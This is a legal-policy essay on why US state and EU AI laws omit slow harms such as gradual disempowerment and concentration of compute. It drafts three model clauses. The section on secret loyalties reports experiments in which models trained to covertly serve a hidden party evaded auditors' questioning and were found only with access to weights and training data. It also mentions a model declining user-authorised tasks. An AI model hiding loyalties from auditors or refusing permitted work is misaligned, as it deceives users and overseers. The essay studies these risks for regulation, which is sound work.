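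In a June 2025 case, the Court considered fines that Greece had imposed on two internet news sites for programmes that violated human dignity. Cole explains that the Greek rule did not clearly cover internet broadcasters. The Court held that EU law required Greece to cover them, but that Greece could not punish them under a rule that left them out. The problem was who had to obey the rule, not the phrase "human dignity", which is at least as broad as many phrases in a law against slow harms.

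An EU drafter can therefore define harm more broadly than an American drafter can, particularly for a duty to assess risks. In *Amazon*, a trade association complained that some of the Digital Services Act's duties were vague, but the judges replied that it had not shown how vagueness stopped those duties from protecting consumers. A fine for "causing disempowerment" would be about as risky in the EU as in the United States.

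Companies also have fewer chances to challenge an EU law before it takes effect. A member state can challenge a new law within about two months of its publication, but a company usually has to wait until an authority applies the law to it, or raise the issue in a national court that can refer it to the EU Court of Justice. Amazon could sue because the Commission had designated its store as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act.

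### Rights to business and expression

Article 16 of the Charter, which is unrelated to Article 16 TFEU, protects the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. In *Amazon*, the General Court accepted that audits, risk assessments and data access for researchers interfere with the freedom to conduct a business. It upheld them because legislators have broad discretion over complex social and economic choices, and a measure fails only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". A law does not fail merely because a milder alternative exists. This lenient test would help a drafter who must rely on forecasts.

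EU law protects companies' expression less than US law does. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), the rule that large platforms must offer recommendations without profiling may restrict how Amazon presents products, but consumer protection justifies it. In *Philip Morris*, the Court of Justice let the EU ban certain factually accurate claims on cigarette packets. The Ninth Circuit would probably strike down a duty on developers to publish forecasts about their models' effect on elections, but such a duty is *open* in the EU if the forecasts leave out trade secrets.

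Rules that control what people may read or say get closer review. In 2022 the Court considered a copyright law that required platforms to try to stop illegal uploads. Poland feared that automatic filters would also block parody and other lawful material. The Court upheld the law because it contained safeguards against this, but warned that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate the right to freedom of expression. Filtering "manipulative" political answers would be harder, since people disagree about which political arguments are manipulative.

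In *Bradshaw v United Kingdom* (2025), a case about Russian influence campaigns, the European Court of Human Rights held that governments must not remain passive when they have evidence of a sufficiently established and imminent threat to democracy, though they have wide discretion over how to respond. The Court is not an EU court, but its case law guides the reading of the Charter. A foreign campaign in the month before an election could be such a threat, but ten years of people asking the same three chatbots for political advice probably would not be, so legislators may be free to act against the latter but have no duty to.

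## Why drafters left these harms out

Legislators in California, New York and Brussels could have done more about slow harms than they did. In public, they rarely gave legal reasons for their choices and talked more about industry's objections and the need for evidence.

### SB 1047 and its pricing clause

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The early text regulated models with a "hazardous capability", meaning they would make certain harms much easier to cause. The list of harms resembled the one in the final bill, with a catch-all for "comparably severe threats to public safety and security".

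Legislative staff soon complained that the wording of developers' duties was vague, though they did not say this of the catch-all. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, called the wording "arguably overly vague". The bill required developers to follow industry best practices without identifying them, and so many duties depended on the word "reasonable" that staff worried about how anyone would interpret them. Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

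The staff also knew about slower harms. They reprinted the advocacy group TechEquity's principle that regulation must address concentrated power, and a 2023 open letter whose signers asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs".

One clause did address concentration. Developers of the largest models and owners of big computing clusters would have had to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could give some competitors better deals than others because they also owned businesses that used these services. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. At the time, Meta was planning to buy 350,000 AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing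 group had 68.

Wiener dropped the pricing clause in August. Writing for another co-sponsor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains that start-ups and larger companies had warned of "unintended consequences". He does not list them, but one could have been that a uniform price list would stop a developer from giving a small start-up a discount. Calvin mentions no legal objection, and a court would probably have upheld the clause as ordinary economic regulation. SB 53 revived the plan for CalCompute but not the pricing clause.

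The catch-all lasted longer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) shows that the committee replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" to simplify the bill. The committee kept the catch-all in slightly different words and allowed damage from cyberattacks to be added up across "multiple related incidents".

Opponents of SB 1047 did raise a constitutional objection. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an industry group's campaign page, calls the bill "questionably constitutional," arguing that code is speech and the bill was a prior restraint on it. The objection concerned what developers would have to do before training or releasing a model, so it would have applied equally if the bill had covered only nerve gas.

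The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". These main reasons, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprinted the following July, were not constitutional. Taken literally, the first objection favours regulating the hiring and lending systems in the slow scenario. But a year after the SB 1047 veto, he vetoed the bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss people.

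### How SB 53 became narrower

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", dangers greater than those people already accept from older technologies such as search engines.

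Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this advice. Committee staff justified the bill's list of causes by arguing that each harmful act would once have required an expert. Job losses might fail such a test, since looms and spreadsheets also replaced workers. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, could replace human work across the whole economy, so the test does not clearly exclude gradual disempowerment.

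In July 2025 the bill defined catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the number of victims had fallen to 50, which widened the definition, but the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed. Suppose a model acting on its own tricks 60 million people into paying $20 each over a year, for a total loss of $1.2 billion. Under the July text this was plausibly one scheme, so the bill covered at least one kind of diffuse harm for a time. Under the enacted text, a developer can argue that it was 60 million separate incidents.

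Nobody explained this deletion separately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a September hearing, lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list include removing independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The staff were aware of slow harms. They warned that people who control powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent, and that chatbots could leave much of the population open to the messages of "a handful of powerful actors". They called the possible effects on jobs, inequality and democracy "profound".

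Severity explains the omission better than lack of evidence does. The staff put workforce displacement among the risks that had already had real effects, and loss of human control among the "less-established" ones, yet of these two SB 53 covers only loss of control. They also wrote that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons "at least in theory". In July the staff had said that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations".

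Three trade associations that wanted further amendments complained that the bill depended too much on a company's revenue and that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error. They also found the phrase "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, which resembles a vagueness argument, though they did not present it as a constitutional one. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did. These developers' voluntary safety frameworks dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, so a law modelled on them was likely to have the same gaps.

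Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt, SB 1047. He probably did not narrow SB 53 to win votes in the Senate, which had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0.

Some of the missing harms appeared in other bills. California's labour federation supported SB 53, though the bill does nothing about job losses, and also sponsored the bill on automated dismissals. In 2026 Wiener addressed concentration with a competition bill, which would apply to platforms worth at least $1 trillion with at least 100 million monthly users, according to the legislative analysis *SB 1074 (Wiener)*. Economic Security California Action, which had defended the pricing clause, was one of the competition bill's sponsors. Anyone who reads only the frontier AI statutes will therefore underestimate legislators' interest in slow harms.

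### What the record cannot show

California's legislators sometimes discuss constitutional risk openly. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that several legislators with other technology bills acknowledged that their measures could face difficult challenges in federal court. Senator Steve Padilla raised possible constitutional problems with SB 243, his own bill on companion chatbots.

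The lack of any such discussion in the September analysis of SB 53 is therefore only weak evidence that constitutional worries did not shape the bill's definition of harm, because legislators receive confidential legal advice and negotiate with lobbyists in private. A drafter might also narrow a bill to avoid a lawsuit and describe the change as addressing the opposition's concerns, since the opposition would be the one to sue. If nobody proposes a clause on gradual disempowerment, there is also no reason to record a legal objection to one.

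### New York follows California

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. The definition had no catch-all, but it did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

In December 2025, Governor Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that legislators replace most of it with California's text, which they did in March 2026. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

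Perault and Ramaswamy had criticised the original bill under the dormant commerce clause. Copying California partly answers their objection, because a developer now faces similar duties in both states, but Hochul's stated reason was consistency. Matching California's law had the side effect of making the slow fraud on 60 million people harder to cover in New York.

| Text | How harm could add up | Catch-all? | Reason given |
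|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | No limit to one incident | Yes | – |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Cyberattack damage could add up over "multiple related incidents" | Yes | Simpler wording |
| SB 53, July 2025 | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | No | Focus on marginal risk |
| SB 53, September 2025 | "single incident" | No | Opposition concerns |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No limit to one incident | No | – |
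| RAISE Act, March 2026 | "single incident" | No | Consistency with California |

### How the EU settled on four risks

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly and leaves much of the detail to the code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Four were the risks that signatories must now always assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation. The other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research.

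In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights and society to a list that companies could choose whether to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that making it voluntary to assess these risks was dangerous and undemocratic. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected risks to reliable information. Industry pushed for a less demanding code, and Meta refused to sign even the final version, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

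The experts compromised in that final version, published in July 2025. They still required signatories to assess four specific risks, but also to look for others. The code's examples of other risks include concentration of power, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions.

The best legal argument for the short compulsory list is that the Act covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which discriminatory hiring software may not need. The drafters also had a practical reason to keep the list short, because the code is voluntary and does little good if companies refuse to sign it. Neither argument depends on the limits of the EU's power over the internal market.

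Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the code send their full risk reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish at most summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether a company considered concentration of power or why it dismissed the risk. The Commission would find it easier to penalise a company that skipped the assessment of weapons risks than one that wrote a brief, superficial assessment of concentration, because the code leaves the assessment of concentration largely to the company's judgement.

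### What Congress could still add

The sponsors of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts can still decide which harms to cover. To address power concentration, they would need to review which harms trigger the regulator's powers and whether the bills exempt the government's own use of AI. A bill about dangerous capabilities could treat a model's secret loyalty to its developer as a security flaw without using the word "power". Gradual disempowerment would need a separate provision, because the models that cause it may be working as their buyers intended.

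### The case for narrow statutes

Defenders of narrow statutes can first argue that structural harms are harder to measure. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps a novice make a nerve agent, fix the problem and test it again. No such test can show whether a model will weaken a parliament over ten years, because that depends on what voters, employers and rival developers do. A company required to prevent this might hire consultants to write a reassuring report, and the regulator would have little basis for rejecting it.

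A broad mandate is also open to political abuse, because an agency that must protect democracy from AI has to decide what threatens democracy. After *Slaughter*, a new federal AI regulator would answer to the president, so a law intended to limit presidential power could increase it.

The costs of complying with a broad law could concentrate the industry further. Chamber of Progress argued in its letter against SB 1047 that even this bill would entrench the largest developers. Wiener replied that the bill covered only a handful of companies, whose models cost more than $100 million to train. Supporters of a law against slow harms could not say the same, because ordinary hiring and lending software also causes such harms. An effective law would have to cover many smaller companies, which are less able to afford lawyers.

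The main reply is that governments cannot manage harms that nobody has measured. Newsom's working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. SB 53 applies that lesson only to catastrophic risk. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, but no agency has to count how many loans or job applications a few models decide. By early 2030, legislators will have four annual reports on critical safety incidents and none on slow harms. They may then conclude that slow harms lack evidence, partly because they did not require anyone to collect it.

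Waiting is also riskier with slow harms. The committee's staff twice quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible. With gradual disempowerment, voters might have lost some of their influence over the legislature by the time they needed to demand a law.

The arguments for narrow statutes are strong against bans and open-ended duties, but much weaker against collecting statistics. A state can ask how many job applications a model ranked without deciding what democracy requires. Poorly chosen figures can still mislead people. For example, the largest AI developers might lose market share while all of their new competitors rent chips from the same cloud company. Legislators could reduce this risk by reviewing the list of figures every year, as California plans to do with its definition of a frontier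 model.

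## Three draft clauses tested against the law

Making a clause precise enough for one legal test can create problems under another, or exclude the harm that prompted the law. The three clauses below are illustrations that borrow from published proposals but are not the text of any bill. Each starts as a rough first draft that a concerned legislator might write.

### Clause one: a count of unreviewed decisions

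> No person shall deploy an AI model that contributes to human disempowerment.

Nearly every useful model arguably does this, since it replaces work that gave somebody a say. The clause is therefore *barred* as too vague, whether Congress or a state enacts it. In the EU, it would also lack a legal basis unless every member state agreed to use Article 352.

The repaired version bans nothing and puts the duty on public agencies.

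> By 1 March each year, every state agency shall publish the number of decisions it issued in the previous year on benefits, licences and taxes, the number that no official reviewed, and the developer of each AI model it used for them. An official reviews a decision only if she has the power to change it and reads the person's file before the agency issues it.

An agency can count these things. If the share of unreviewed decisions rises from 40% to 85% in two years, people can see the change without agreeing on what disempowerment means. The agency has to keep the records itself, because government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought. The paper proposes comprehensive logs of the US government's AI use that would legally count as federal records.

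The First Amendment doesn't stop a legislature from giving orders to its own agencies. Large employers and banks have speech rights, but a legislature could probably include them too, since it would be requesting figures about their own operations. A similar duty could apply to AI developers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation under which firms would disclose AI's role in building new models. A legislature could safely require developers to report the share of code changes that no employee approved, but not to write an essay on what automated research means for society.

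A state cannot make federal agencies report, but Congress can. Much of the data on military and intelligence uses, which worry Forethought most, would be secret, but Congress could have it sent to its own committees.

If an agency publishes nothing, a state can let residents sue in state court, where Article III does not apply. False figures are more dangerous than missing ones, so the state auditor should also check a random sample of the logs.

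In the EU, Article 114 TFEU is a poor basis for this clause, because counting how a Portuguese tax office reaches its decisions doesn't remove a barrier to trade. Article 338 TFEU fits better because it lets the Parliament and the Council, by qualified majority, adopt measures to produce statistics that the Union needs for its activities, which include supervising the AI Act. However, EU statistics are usually totals, so a citizen might learn the figure for her country but not for her tax office.

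The repaired clause is *open* in both systems. The number may still mislead, because a file counts as reviewed even if an official skims it for ten seconds and accepts the model's answer. Publishing the median time that officials spend on each file would help a little. Even with accurate figures, the clause measures only one part of gradual disempowerment, the state's declining need for its own staff. It does not slow that decline, and as drafted it leaves out the economy and culture.

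### Clause two: a ban on secret loyalties

> No person shall offer a manipulative AI model.

The First Amendment bars this in the United States. A drafter can get further by starting from deception about whom a product serves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives a definition of secret loyalty that suits a statute. A model has a secret loyalty if someone intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and operators, auditors, users and others affected do not know about it.

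Published proposals on secret loyalties mostly avoid bans. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend government exercises in attacking models, voluntary security standards, information sharing and research programmes. The closest bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner (2026) introduced in July. It would require AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a user, to act in the user's best interests. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill focuses on agents for online shopping and similar activities. It would not obviously cover a model that writes code for an army.

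A repaired clause could combine the two approaches.

> (1) No person shall knowingly build or alter a model so that, while doing a user's task, it serves an undisclosed party in a way that harms the user's finances, property, legal rights or computer security.
>
> (2) A party is undisclosed unless the provider names it to the user in plain words before the task begins.
>
> (3) A provider acts knowingly if it leaves such behavior in place 30 days after the attorney general describes it in writing.
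>
> (4) Researchers may build such models for study if they do not release them for ordinary use.

Without the list of losses in subsection (1), "against the user's interests" would be almost as vague as "manipulative". Tests of models offer some support for concrete duties. Loyal Agents, a research project, told a model its fiduciary duties and tested it on 47 scenarios. The model complied almost perfectly with specific rules, such as refusing kickbacks, but did worse on the general spirit of loyalty, sometimes declining tasks the user had authorised. The dataset is small, and a company's legal duty is not the same as a model's instructions, but specific rules would also be easier for inspectors to check.

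Without subsection (4), the clause would ban useful research. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to favour a particular party under certain conditions, to learn whether auditors could detect it. Criminalising their experiment would mainly help people who build such models for actual use.

**Speech.** It is close to ordinary fraud when a travel agent's model secretly books more expensive hotels in return for commission, and closer to sabotage when a coding model plants security holes for its developer. The clause does not apply to a chatbot that secretly favours a political party, because a user who changes her vote has not suffered any of the losses the clause lists. A legislature could cover covert political favouritism in a separate subsection, but that subsection would be *burdened*, and the statute should let a court strike it down without striking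 down the rest.

**State or federal power.** A state should limit the clause to models that companies offer to people in the state. After the pork case, the law probably would not be invalid just because the same model is sold everywhere. The bigger risk to a state version is that Congress could override it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September were considering a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. The bills under consideration in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

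**Enforcement.** Private lawsuits would achieve little, because users cannot see when an agent steers them to an affiliated company, and each user usually loses only a small amount (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026). Public officials have trouble detecting this steering too. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who could only question the models under realistic conditions could not tell the disloyal ones from the others. Asking a model outright never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. In another experiment (Foundation for American Innovation, *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*), auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. The clause therefore needs to give officials the power to inspect both.

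The inspector also needs to be independent of the person who might benefit. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the executive branch has good reason to find loyalties to a developer or a foreign state, but not to its own leaders. The executive branch also has great influence over AI companies through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases, so a company might please the president without being ordered to. The think tank would have the Government Accountability Office or a similar body test the models. State attorneys general could then act on the published results, at least against models sold in their states.

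**EU legal basis.** Article 114 would support the clause for commercial models, because differing national rules on hidden loyalties would make it harder to sell one model across the Union. But the EU could not apply the clause to a model that a government uses only for its army.

The repaired clause is *open* in the EU and the United States for the losses it lists. The most serious remaining objection is that prosecutors might never win a case. They would have to find the loyalty and then prove who put it there and what that person knew. This would be hard because, as *AI Agents are not ready* observes, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour. Each company could blame the others, particularly if one supplied the training data and another wrote the instructions.

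Even a ban that leads to few convictions could be useful, because employees have better legal protection when the conduct they report is unlawful. Published specifications would also help. If a company's specification says that a model serves only its user, investigators have a specific claim to test. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants developers to publish system specifications and evaluation results.

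The clause covers much of what people fear from secret loyalties, provided someone discovers them, but little of what they mean by manipulation. Flattery and one-sided argument stay legal, as does any conflict of interest that a company discloses. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure inadequate because users cannot see the options an agent rejected. They would impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers that also limits their use of customers' data and requires consent before certain high-stakes actions. Even that broader duty would not cover accidents. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and the company said it had not intended this. The repaired clause would not have applied at first, because nobody had knowingly caused the behaviour, nor after a warning, because the users had lost no money,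 property, rights or security.

### Clause three: approval above 30 per cent

> No company shall hold excessive AI power in this state.

The clause is *barred* as too vague because "excessive" could refer to profits, users or political influence. A state cap on national holdings would usually fail too, so the repaired version belongs in a federal statute.

> (1) A company needs the Commission's approval to buy, build or lease training compute if it would then control more than 30 per cent of the national pool.
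>
> (2) The pool is the total capacity, in H100-equivalents, of all chips in the United States able to train large AI models, as the Commission publishes each January.
>
> (3) A company that leases chips for a year or more controls them, and their owner does not.
>
> (4) The Commission shall approve within 120 days unless fewer than three other companies could supply enough compute to train a frontier model.

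An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the conversion with Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is imperfect because chips differ in how well they do particular jobs, but a company can calculate it from published specifications.

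Suppose the pool is 10 million H100-equivalents. A firm with 28% controls 2.8 million and wants to buy a company with 5%, or 500,000. Together they would have 3.3 million, or 33%, so the firm needs approval. It could avoid needing approval by first arranging to sell 300,000 to someone else, which would leave it with exactly 30% after the purchase.

Building new capacity enlarges the pool as well as the firm's share, so the firm could add about 285,000 H100-equivalents before it reached the threshold, since (2.8 + 0.285) / (10 + 0.285) is just under 30%. If it bought existing chips instead, it would reach the threshold at 200,000. A firm can also pass 30% without doing anything. If its rivals retired a million H100-equivalents, its 2.8 million would become 31% of what remained. Subsection (1) therefore applies only when a company buys, builds or leases capacity.

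Deciding what to count is harder. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, show that a company's share depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so they would have almost no share if the law counted only the chips a company owns. The last row of the table divides the median estimate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the total for the five leading developers.

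| What counts | Pool | Company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | World AI compute | Google | About 25% |
| Chips used | World AI compute | OpenAI | About 10–15% |
| Chips used | Compute of five leading developers | OpenAI | 28% |

The first figure is an Epoch estimate reported by tbreak, a technology site, and the second comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The third is very uncertain. It runs from 22% to 33% across Epoch's range for OpenAI, with the other four developers at their medians, so nobody outside the companies could say whether OpenAI was above the threshold. A regulator would have to require owners and large customers to report their holdings. It should also count chips by what they can do, whatever their use. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, and a rule that counted only research chips would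 give companies a reason to relabel them.

**Speech.** The rule covers every large user of AI chips, which makes it less vulnerable than a cap on chatbot developers alone, but Congress would still need reasons unrelated to balancing public debate. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) suggests one besides prices and outages: researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems.

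Congress must also defend the number. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed a merger unlawful because the combined bank would have had at least 30% of the local market. The 2023 federal merger guidelines presumed harm when a merged firm would have more than 30% and the deal added more than 100 points to a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The example would add 280 points (33² − 28² − 5²). Limits on inputs have a precedent too. *LLM Harms* (2025) reports that some antitrust scholars propose "compute quotas" modelled on limits on how much radio spectrum a telecoms company may hold. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned its fixed limit in 2003 and began examining deals that would give one company about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area, an approach close to clause three's.

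**Federal power.** Congress can regulate the trade in chips and data centres because it is interstate commerce. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) defends a bill to break up health-care conglomerates by citing similar ownership bans for railways and banks. Clause three also would not take chips that anyone already owns, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a tax equal to a 50% equity stake in large AI companies, as described in the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*.

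**Enforcement.** The president would control the Commission and could trade approvals for political favours. Subsection (4) limits this by setting a deadline and a single ground for refusal. The Commission could still approve everything a friendly company wants, so Congress could let competitors and customers challenge approvals in court. A developer about to lose its only alternative supplier of chips would probably have standing.

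**EU legal basis.** The EU could try to base the clause on Article 114, which supports the Digital Markets Act, if member states were starting to adopt different limits on compute. Otherwise it might have to extend its merger rules, which would require every member state to agree because those rules rest partly on Article 352. The 30% share would also have to be measured against chips in Europe only, so a company could stay below it there while dominating compute worldwide.

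The repaired clause is *burdened* in both systems. In the United States, the part on buying other companies is close to *open* because it resembles ordinary merger control, while the part on building is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Google might object that renting out most of its chips would lower its share under the clause, even though it could still decide whom to supply when the leases ended. If the law instead counted those chips for both Google and the company renting them, the shares could add up to more than 100%, so a challenger would have something to criticise under either rule.

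The clause would prevent one company from gaining a commanding share of compute, but it would allow three companies to hold 29% each. Another estimate from Epoch AI puts the combined share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The clause would not make any of them sell any chips. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes stopping cloud companies from also competing in the market for AI models, which would do more. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards.

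### What the narrowing loses

If all three repaired clauses had been in force throughout the slow scenario with the three firms, clause one would have produced a yearly table on the public agencies. Clause two would not have applied, because the models did what their buyers wanted, and neither would clause three, as long as each firm stayed at or below 30%. People would have lost just as much influence, though they would have known more about it.

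The clauses work better against a deliberate seizure of power. A developer that secretly made a military system loyal to itself would violate clause two if the system compromised the army's security. A president who openly ordered systems that obeyed only him would not violate it, because the loyalty would not be secret. Clauses two and three depend on identifying a person who did something specific, which is easier when someone is plotting to take power than when thousands of managers are trying to save money.

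A legislature can make up for some of this loss by deciding individual cases itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list sensitive areas of government and ban specified types of AI there by default. A president who wanted to use such AI in one of these areas would submit a detailed plan, including who could use the system and its safeguards. Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill to permit the use.

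The default ban can be precise, so it does not raise the vagueness problem of clause one. Members of Congress voting on a particular plan can still consider whether it would weaken human control over the state, a question too vague for a criminal statute. Because Congress grants permission by ordinary law, the scheme also avoids the Supreme Court's ban on vetoes by congressional committees. It is probably *open* for civilian agencies and *burdened* for decisions in battle. It would not cover private employers or banks, and a Congress loyal to the president could approve every plan he sent.
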